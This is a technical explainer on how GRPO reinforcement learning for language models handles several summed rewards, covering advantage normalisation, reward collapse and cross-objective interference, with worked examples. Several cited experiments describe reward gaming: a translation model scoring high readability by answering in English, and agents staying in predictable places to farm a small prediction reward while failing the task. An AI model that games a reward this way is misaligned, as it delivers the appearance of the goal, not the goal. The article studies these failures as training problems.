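# Combining rewards of unequal difficulty in reinforcement learning for language models

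## How a language model is trained on several rewards at once

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, in which a large language model learns to predict text, and usually some fine-tuning on example answers. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources for the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests.

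Developers often want a model's answer to be correct, reasonably short, in the required format and safe to give. Each of these objectives has its own reward function, which turns an answer into a number. The usual way to train on all of them is to add up the numbers. When the objectives differ in difficulty, the easy ones can supply most of the training signal while performance on a harder one stalls or even gets worse.

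### From rollouts to an advantage

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model answers it several times, choosing words with some randomness, so the answers differ. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The reward function scores every rollout. In the simplest case, it gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The model attempts each problem several times so that the attempts can be compared. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts at one problem. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the model cannot learn from them, because it needs both successes to imitate and failures to move away from.

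The advantage turns that contrast into a number for each rollout. A positive advantage means that the update makes the rollout more likely, a negative one that it makes it less likely, and the size sets how strongly. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over answers, and the basic policy-gradient update for one prompt is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

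Here $q$ is the prompt, $G$ the number of rollouts, $o_i$ the $i$-th rollout, $A_i$ its advantage, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces it. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Multiplying by $A_i$ scales this direction, reversing it if $A_i$ is negative, and the optimiser updates the parameters using the average over the rollouts. Wang and colleagues note that pretraining uses the same formula with the multiplier fixed at 1, so the model learns to imitate every token of its data equally. In reinforcement learning the multiplier depends on the reward, and the developer's goals can affect training only through it.

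Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of computing that multiplier. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate value model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and takes the group itself as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

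If four rollouts are scored with a binary reward and only the first is correct, the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four are correct, the correct rollouts get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four have the same reward, every deviation is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero, so in practice the group contributes nothing.

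(Some authors divide the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ before taking the root. The advantages in the example then become +1.5 and −0.5. This rescales all the numbers in a group by the same factor and changes nothing about their order or their proportions.)

In the basic version of GRPO, all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, training therefore discourages all ten, and it reinforces any padding in a correct answer. GRPO also has a clipping safeguard, which limits how much an update can gain by moving a token's probability far from its value at sampling time. A second safeguard, the KL penalty, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model and subtracts that measure from the training objective, though some recent recipes leave it out.

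*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a large study of training recipes, compared three options on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model: dividing by the standard deviation of the group, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, and not dividing. All three performed similarly. But these runs rewarded only correct answers, so the finding may not hold for a sum of several rewards.

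### Adding a second and a third reward

The formula needs one number per rollout, so with several objectives something has to merge the scores first. The standard approach, in the notation of *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), is a weighted sum over the $n$ objectives:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The developer picks the weights, and GRPO then treats $r_{\text{sum}}$ exactly as it would treat a single reward.

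Typical components are simple checks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper that proposes normalising each reward separately, use a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens in their mathematics experiments. In their experiments on tool calling, where the model has to issue commands to outside software, a format reward of 1 goes to outputs with all the required fields in the right order. Suppose a developer combines the three kinds with equal weights of 1 and samples four rollouts:

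| Rollout | Correct | Within length limit | Right format | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |

The sums have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Rollout D meets every criterion, and the update makes it more likely, as the developer wanted. Rollout A is correct and B is wrong, but both receive an advantage of zero. This is an example of what researchers call reward collapse.

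Rewarding correctness alone would avoid the difficulty of combining rewards, and DeepSeek came close to doing this with R1-Zero, the experimental model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave equal weight to an accuracy reward and a format reward, and used the latter only to make the model put its reasoning between designated tags. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

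For the successor, R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. The company found in tests that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people prefer text they can read.

A length term is another common addition, since long answers take more time and compute to produce. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), some designs reward a desired length, and others favour short answers as long as accuracy holds up. One encourages longer reasoning on wrong answers and shorter reasoning on right ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists an outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward for its reasoning and agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which still uses GRPO to train specialist models, applies different length penalties and context windows to create three modes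 of reasoning effort.

A model can be trained on several objectives without adding their rewards on the same rollout. In the final stage of R1's training, each general query came from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and its rollouts received that dataset's preference score. The two scores were not added together, but training on one objective could still affect the other because they shared the model's parameters. The weighted sum matters when one rollout receives several scores, as with R1's language reward.

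### Four things that can make rewards unequal

People often say that one reward is "easier" or "bigger" than another, and they may mean any of four things.

The model may already meet an objective before training begins. If 98% of rollouts are in the right format, for example, the format objective is saturated, and the model has very little left to learn from it.

A model may be able to learn an objective quickly, and its initial performance is a poor guide to how quickly. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B exceeded the 4,000-token length limit on 91.5% of its answers to AIME problems and on 35% of its answers to MATH, an easier set. But its length reward nearly reached the maximum within about 100 training steps. The length limit was thus an easy objective, and it became saturated once the model had learned it.

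The model may almost never meet the objective. If 2% of rollouts solve a problem, most groups contain no successful rollouts to reinforce, so the objective gives very little signal at the start. Learning may speed up later, because a model that succeeds more often produces more examples to learn from.

A reward may also have a larger numerical range, which has nothing to do with difficulty. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) adds up rewards for correctness (at most 4.0), format (at most 1.5) and marking the solution with a tag (at most 1.0), plus a score for reasoning steps. The safety training in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) adds an alignment score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2, then subtracts a length penalty that starts at 400 tokens per turn and grows in proportion to the excess. Under that formula, a turn of 2,000 tokens loses 4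 points, more than the best possible alignment score. Range wouldn't matter in GRPO with a single reward, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten and the factor cancels, but it doesn't cancel when only one reward in a sum is scaled. Range is the simplest of the four to correct, because a developer can divide each reward by its known maximum before training starts. Success rates change during training, so no constant chosen in advance can correct for them.

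What GRPO can use from a reward is its variation within the group, and for a binary reward the success rate fixes this. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout for a given prompt earns the reward. Since $r$ is 0 or 1, $r^2 = r$, so the mean of $r^2$ is also $p$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The table adds the standard deviation and the chance that a whole group agrees, which Bay and Yearick give as $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

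| Success rate $p$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Standard deviation | Chance that 4 rollouts all agree | Chance that 16 rollouts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 92% | 72% |

The top and bottom rows show the same variance for an objective that the model has nearly mastered, with two percentage points left to gain, and one that it nearly always fails, with 98 left to gain. An objective with a 50% success rate has almost thirteen times that variance.

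With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for a small variance. One correct rollout among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas each correct rollout gets +1 when half are correct. The group's overall update is still smaller with one success, because fewer rollouts are correct. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for a binary reward equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. That standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in sixteen and 0.5 for eight.

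On real data, all the rollouts in a group often receive the same reward. From the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model made by Meta, on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. In their simulated training run, the share of such groups rose over time as the model came to always solve more of the problems. When rewards are summed, a component that is the same for every rollout in a group adds the same amount to every total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The component then has no influence on the update for that prompt, whatever its weight.

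All of this applies to each prompt separately, so the average reward curve that a developer watches during training doesn't show how many groups are informative. An average of 0.5 over a dataset can mean that the model solves each prompt about half the time, in which case nearly every group of sixteen is informative. It can also mean that the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, in which case no group is informative.

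A developer who sets the weights in a sum of rewards presumably wants the model to learn the objectives in roughly those proportions. How closely does the model do so when one objective is saturated, another improves within a hundred steps, and it almost never succeeds at a third? Where it falls short, which changes to the rewards, the weights or the normalisation restore learning on the harder objective, and how much do they reduce learning on the others?

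## What is lost when rewards are added before they are normalised

With joint normalisation, a reward's share of the training signal can differ widely from the weight the developer gave it. The size of the difference follows from the advantage formula.

### How much of the advantage each reward determines

Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within a group and $\sigma$ that of the weighted sum. Subtracting the mean of a sum is the same as subtracting the mean of each component, so the advantage of rollout $i$ splits into one part per reward:

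$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma}$$

Within a group, the advantage always has a variance of 1. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the variances of the parts add up to that 1, and reward $k$ supplies the fraction

$$s_k = \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

This fraction is the reward's effective weight. For example, if two binary rewards have equal declared weights, and 50% of rollouts earn the easy one and 2% earn the hard one, their variances are 0.25 and 0.0196. The easy reward then supplies 0.25/0.2696, or about 93%, of the variance, and the hard one supplies about 7%.

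Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the same imbalance as a correlation. For equal weights and a very large group, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

where $X_k$ is the sum of reward $k$'s covariances with the other rewards. Without covariance this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma$, whose square is the variance share. In the example, the advantage has a correlation of 0.96 with the easy reward and 0.27 with the hard one. A negative covariance lowers a reward's influence further.

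The variance share is also related to the size of each reward's part of the parameter update. Bay and Yearick proved their identity for a single binary reward, but the same algebra works for each part of a sum. Reward $k$'s part of the update is $w_k\sigma_k^2/\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradients of the rollouts that earned the reward and those that didn't. If those differences are about equally long for both rewards, the easy reward's part of the update is almost thirteen times as long as the hard one's.

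The imbalance changes during training. With the hard reward fixed at a 2% success rate, the easy reward's share is as follows:

| Success rate on the easy reward | Its variance | Its share of the advantage's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 50% |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 20% |

An easy objective dominates the training signal while the model is still learning it, and its share falls as the model comes to meet it consistently. An objective that the model meets from the start therefore interferes little with learning a harder one. The harm to the harder objective depends on what the model learns while the easy one dominates.

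It is debatable whether a 93% share is an error. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that adding rewards before normalising them follows the declared objective if the weights apply to the raw rewards. A developer who gives brevity and correctness one point each has declared the two points equally valuable, even if the points for brevity are quicker to gain. On this reading, the rewards influence the update unequally, but the objective is still the one the developer declared. However, the sum is the wrong objective for a developer who wants similar progress on both or thinks a short wrong answer is worthless.

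### Groups in which the hard reward has no effect

The 7% is an average over many groups. In about 72% of groups of 16, no rollout earns the hard reward, and the easy reward alone determines the advantage. In most of the other groups, exactly one rollout earns the hard reward. The hard reward then has a variance of 0.059, about a fifth of the total if half the rollouts earn the easy reward and we ignore covariance.

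Larger groups help, but they require more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate how many rollouts a group needs to deliver 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. At a 2% success rate, even a group of 64 has a 27% chance of containing no success.

There is earlier theory on this for a single reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper bound on the gradient of the expected reward for one input:

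$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on input $x$, $L$ the length of the output, $\gamma$ a measure of how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward under the model. The gradient goes to zero as $\sigma(x)$ does, even if the expected reward is far below its maximum. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't correct this because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

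Razin and colleagues studied GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose rewards were low on average and barely varied, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the reward on them. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better, because it taught the model to produce some successful outputs. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs led to 96% of the reward reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

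GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. When a developer adds an easy reward to a hard one, most of that standard deviation comes from the easy reward, so the division helps the hard reward less than it did before.

### One group of sixteen rollouts

Suppose a developer gives one point for brevity and one for correctness, and a group of 16 answers contains eight that are short and wrong, one that is long and correct, and seven that are long and wrong. The first nine answers each total 1 and the other seven total 0, so the mean is 9/16 = 0.5625 and the standard deviation is √(0.5625 × 0.4375) = 0.496. The eight short wrong answers and the long correct one all get the same advantage, 0.4375/0.496 = +0.88, and the seven long wrong answers get −0.5625/0.496 = −1.13.

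| Kind of answer | Number | Total reward | Part from brevity | Part from correctness | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 8 | 1 | +1.01 | −0.13 | +0.88 |
| Long, correct | 1 | 1 | −1.01 | +1.89 | +0.88 |
| Long, wrong | 7 | 0 | −1.01 | −0.13 | −1.13 |

The update reinforces the correct answer and each of the eight short wrong answers equally, so the wrong answers together receive eight times as much positive advantage as the correct one. Each may be wrong in a different way, but they are all short, so the update reinforces shortness most consistently.

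With a reward for correctness alone, the correct answer would have had an advantage of +3.87 and every wrong answer −0.26. Adding the point for brevity cuts the correct answer's advantage by more than three quarters and turns the short wrong answers from slightly discouraged into encouraged. Overall, the advantage in this group has a correlation of 0.88 with brevity and 0.23 with correctness. (The rewards are negatively correlated here, so the squares of these numbers don't add up to 1.)

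If the model later gives only short answers to this problem, every answer will get the same brevity reward, and normalisation will cancel it. One correct answer among sixteen would then get +3.87 again. But the model would have to solve the problem with a short answer at least some of the time, and in this group it solved it only with a long one.

### Translation models that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues tested joint normalisation on English-to-Japanese translation with three models of about 3 billion parameters. They added two rewards. BLEURT, a learned metric, scores how well a translation matches a human reference, and jReadability scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The standard deviation of the readability reward stayed above that of the accuracy reward throughout training, so by their theorem readability should dominate the advantage. They compared joint normalisation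 with a version that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and with their own method, MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately. Each cell gives accuracy, then readability:

| Model | Before training | Joint normalisation | Joint, without the division | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
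| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Under joint normalisation all three models gained readability and lost accuracy. The Llama model did so most, and its readability scores also had the highest variance. It had found that jReadability gives high scores to text without difficult Japanese words, including text without any Japanese. It rendered a sentence about technology changing people's lives as a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained Llama model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, against 68.8% after separate normalisation. (For the other two models, the judge still preferred the output after joint training to the original.)

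The same thing happened in Chinese with a different readability metric. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's translations weren't in Chinese. After training, the share was 68.7% with joint normalisation and 5.6% with separate normalisation.

A flaw in the readability metrics that was easy to exploit also contributed to this failure, and repairing it removed most of the problem. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, only 1.2% of the jointly trained model's translations were not in Chinese. The judge preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for separate normalisation. In translation from German and Russian into English, the two methods gave nearly the same scores. Unequal variance made training favour readability over accuracy, but this did severe damage only before the flaw was repaired.

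A further experiment shows that variance can also be mere noise. The model had to choose among 50 options with three rewards, whose random noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. It was slow to find good options under joint normalisation, with or without the division, and faster under separate normalisation. All three rewards rank the options identically on average, so no objective was easier to learn than the others. Instead, the noisiest reward obscured the most precise one. A large effective weight may therefore mean that the model is learning an objective quickly, or that the objective's score is unreliable.

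### Different results, same advantage

Adding first also discards information about which rewards a rollout earned. Liu and colleagues illustrate this reward collapse in the GDPO paper with the smallest possible case, two rollouts and two binary rewards. Each rollout has a total of 0, 1 or 2, which gives six combinations if one ignores order. Joint normalisation maps them to two patterns of advantages. (They divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation, hence 0.71.)

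| Totals of the two rollouts | Joint normalisation | Joint, without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1 and +1 |

Liu and colleagues argue that a rollout that earns both rewards should produce a stronger signal than one that earns only one, when each is compared with a rollout that earns neither. Dividing by the standard deviation erases that difference, and leaving out the division restores it. Adding the rewards causes a separate loss, which remains even without the division. If both rollouts in a group of two have a total of 1, each gets an advantage of zero, even if they earned different rewards. In larger groups, Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division only modestly increased the number of distinct advantages.

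Reward collapse also occurs with continuous rewards. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, trained models to describe images, using continuous scores for precision, coverage and language quality. They prove that if the other rollouts in a group stay fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on the total of its scores. A precise but incomplete caption can therefore get the same advantage as a complete but careless one.

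The number of distinct advantages is a weak argument on its own, however. If the declared weights match how the developer would trade one objective against another, two rollouts with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. Giving them the same advantage does harm when the developer wouldn't accept that trade, as with the short wrong answers in the group of sixteen.

### Leaving out the division by the standard deviation

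Some training recipes already drop the division by the standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to multiple rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such variant, Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ can't rebalance the rewards within a group. Every part of every rollout's advantage is divided by the same number, so the ratio between the brevity part and the correctness part doesn't change. Ichihara and colleagues find the same correlations for Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, as for GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the divisor as a scaling coefficient common to the whole group. In its example of four rollouts with three rewards, one reward with a large range contributes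 91.1% of the variance from which that coefficient is computed.

The divisor does change how much one group counts compared with another. For a single binary reward, Bay and Yearick show that leaving out the division makes the size of a group's update proportional to $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. A group of 16 with one success then counts for about a quarter as much as an evenly split group, instead of about half. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

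The weight between groups can matter a good deal. Hu and colleagues changed only the common divisor, replacing its covariances with correlations, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with seven rewards. The model solved 24.1% of the test problems, compared with 15.8% with ordinary GRPO. Across four model sizes and four benchmarks, the average gain was between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points.

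In the translation experiment, leaving out the division reduced the loss of accuracy in Japanese for all three models, although the balance between the rewards was the same. This is probably because both metrics vary by much less than 1, so without the division the advantages were smaller relative to the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point. The Qwen model's scores didn't change. In Chinese, the Llama model still produced the wrong language 70.7% of the time without the division.

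Liu and colleagues tested the variant on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1, a correctness reward between −3 and 3, and four rollouts per prompt. They averaged five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Joint normalisation | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Joint, without the division | 29.26% | 0% |

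Accuracy hardly changed, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability in training. The role of the divisor suggests a more specific explanation, though their experiment doesn't test it directly. In some groups, all the rollouts have the same correctness score and differ only in format. These groups give the clearest signal about format, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies it.

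Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation can greatly reduce the advantage for correct format relative to the advantage for correctness. Suppose one of four rollouts has the right format and all four have the same correctness score. The formatted rollout's advantage is +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. In another group, where format is constant and the correctness scores are −3, −3, 3 and 3, the better rollouts get +1 with the division and +3 without it. Without the division, the formatted rollout's advantage therefore falls from 1.73 times that of the correct rollouts to a quarter of it, about a sevenfold reduction.

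*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) confirms that the division can amplify a minor reward in this way. Wang trained AI agents on simulated household tasks, with 10 points for success and a small extra reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward was the main remaining source of variation, and the division scaled it up to full strength. The largest advantages in such groups stayed between about 7 and 9 even when Wang varied the coefficient on the prediction reward from 0.01 to 0.1. They could be that large because the normalisation covered up to 200 individual steps. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, and their success rate fell to 1% or less. When Wang left out only the division, success was 51.6%, about the same as without the prediction reward. Such amplification would help a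 model learn a format, but it did harm here because maximising the small reward led away from the task.

The explanation for the 0% result depends heavily on the difference in range. If correctness had also been scored 0 or 1, with two of the four rollouts correct, the formatted rollout's advantage would have fallen only from 1.73 to 1.5 times that of the correct ones. Olaleye and colleagues make the same point about binary rewards in groups of four, where the standard deviation can take only two nonzero values, which are close together. The explanation is also incomplete, because without a useful format signal, compliance would be expected to stay near its initial 4.74%. It fell to zero, so training on correctness may have moved the model away from the required format. A run without the division, with both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, would show how much of the failure came from the difference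 in range.

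## When learning the easier objective makes the harder one worse

An easy objective that dominates the advantage can slow down learning on a harder one. It can also make the model worse at the harder one, as Liu and colleagues observed in their mathematics experiments. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B for 500 steps on competition problems, with one point each for correctness and for keeping to the 4,000-token limit. Each group had 16 rollouts, and no response could run past 8,000 tokens. They compared joint with separate normalisation:

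| Training steps | Joint normalisation | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | Length reward rises to nearly its maximum, correctness falls | The same |
| About 100 to 400 | Correctness recovers | Correctness recovers further |
| After about 400 | Correctness falls again, the longest response in each batch grows sharply | Correctness keeps rising, the longest response keeps shrinking |

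The early fall happened under both methods, so joint normalisation can't be the whole cause. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two rewards compete and that the model satisfies the easier one first. Before training, the model exceeded the length limit on most AIME problems, so it had to shorten its reasoning before it had learned to solve them briefly.

They attribute the later decline to the imprecise advantages of joint normalisation. A small calculation suggests how this imprecision could weaken control of length. Suppose that eight of 16 answers are correct and that one of the correct ones is too long. Under joint normalisation, it has the same total reward as the eight short wrong answers, and all nine get an advantage of −0.88. Under separate normalisation, the short wrong answers get −0.74 and the overlong one gets −2.87, because it is the only one of the 16 to miss the length reward.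 Separate normalisation therefore discourages a rare overlong answer much more strongly. This might explain why responses grew longer under joint normalisation, but not why correctness also fell.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call it cross-objective interference when training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse. They derive a condition for when a single training step improves an objective. Let $s$ be the combined score, $r_m$ the reward for objective $m$, and $\eta$ the size of the step. The expected reward then changes by

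$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m] = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

where the covariance runs over the model's answers to a prompt $q$, and the outer average runs over prompts. For a small enough step, an objective improves if its reward tends to be high when the combined score is high, and gets worse if its reward tends to be low then.

The derivation assumes an idealised step that multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For small $\eta$, this multiplies each probability by about $1 + \eta(s - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score for the prompt. Weighting the resulting changes in probability by $r_m$ and adding them up gives the covariance.

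For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first term is never negative, but it is small for an objective that the model almost never meets, so negative covariances with easier rewards can outweigh it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign within each group. With equal weights, the right-hand side is the numerator of the correlation formula in *MO-GRPO*.

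Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem, and a developer adds up one point each for correctness, brevity and clarity:

| Kind of answer | Number | Correct | Short | Clear | Total | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long, unclear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Wrong, short, clear | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |

Correctness has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. No answer is both correct and short, so the covariance of correctness with brevity is 0 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. The covariance of correctness with clarity is also −0.16, so its covariance with the total is 0.16 − 0.16 − 0.16 = −0.16. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that accuracy falls by 0.016, from 20% to 18.4%, and the exact idealised step gives the same figure after rounding. Fifty such steps would reduce accuracy to about 0.2%, while the average total kept rising.

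Separate normalisation wouldn't help here, because all three rewards have the same standard deviation and the advantages would be the same. Brevity and clarity also agree on every answer, so the sum counts one difference between the answers twice. *GEOMA*, which proposes a way to combine rewards that accounts for their correlations, makes this criticism of separate normalisation in general. It adds that when rewards are negatively correlated, models can exploit the easy objectives at the expense of the hard ones.

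The sign of the covariance depends on which answers the model currently produces. If one of the two correct answers were also short and clear, the covariance would be zero, and if both were, it would be +0.16. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues similarly trace conflicts between objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, to the training data, and use reward models to identify samples that can improve all the objectives together.

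### Why the law doesn't explain the early fall in correctness

With two binary rewards of equal weight, as in the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the covariance of correctness with the total reward can't be negative. A correct answer has a total of at least 1 and a wrong answer a total of at most 1, whatever their lengths, so correct answers never have a lower average total. A larger idealised step can't reduce accuracy either, because it multiplies the probability of any correct answer by at least as much as that of any wrong one. Under separate normalisation, the covariance of correctness with the advantage is $\sigma_1(1+\rho)$, where $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of correctness and $\rho$ is its correlation with the length reward. This can't be negative, since $\rho$ is at least −1.

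The early fall in correctness must therefore have another cause. This inference comes from applying Lu and Jiang's formula to the rewards of Liu and colleagues, and it appears in neither paper.

One possible explanation is that the idealised step can adjust the probability of each answer separately, whereas a real update changes parameters shared by all answers and prompts. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for a short one. Half of its answers to a problem are short, and 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are correct. Accuracy is 50%, and the covariance of correctness with the total reward is 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10, so an idealised step would raise accuracy, by making short correct answers more likely and long wrong ones less likely. But if the model can quickly learn only how long its answers should be, the update will make them shorter, because short answers have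 an average total of 1.2 and long ones 0.8. Accuracy then falls towards 20%.

The same could happen across prompts. When a group has no correct answer, the model learns only to be brief, and it may then be brief on problems that it can solve only at length. Liu and colleagues didn't measure either effect, so it remains a hypothesis that shared parameters explain what happened in their runs.

### Accuracy, clarity and conciseness

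Lu and Jiang looked for interference using 300 training and 100 test problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Two of their three binary rewards were for clarity and conciseness. The clarity reward required a marked final answer and visible steps. The conciseness reward went to answers shorter than the average of all rollouts so far, so the standard became stricter as the model's answers got shorter.

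The study compared its own method with nine established ways of combining objectives, five of which merge the rewards and four the gradients. It tested all ten on three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improved after that peak.

By this definition, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed equal-weight sum showed interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. All 30 runs used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, without clipping. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, 20 of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

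Accuracy can also fall when a model trains on accuracy alone, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective separately. They averaged three runs for each row:

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0% | – | 3.0% | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 89.3% | 505 |
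| Clarity only | 13.4% | 34.9 points | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 15.3 points | 0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 99.2% | 113 |

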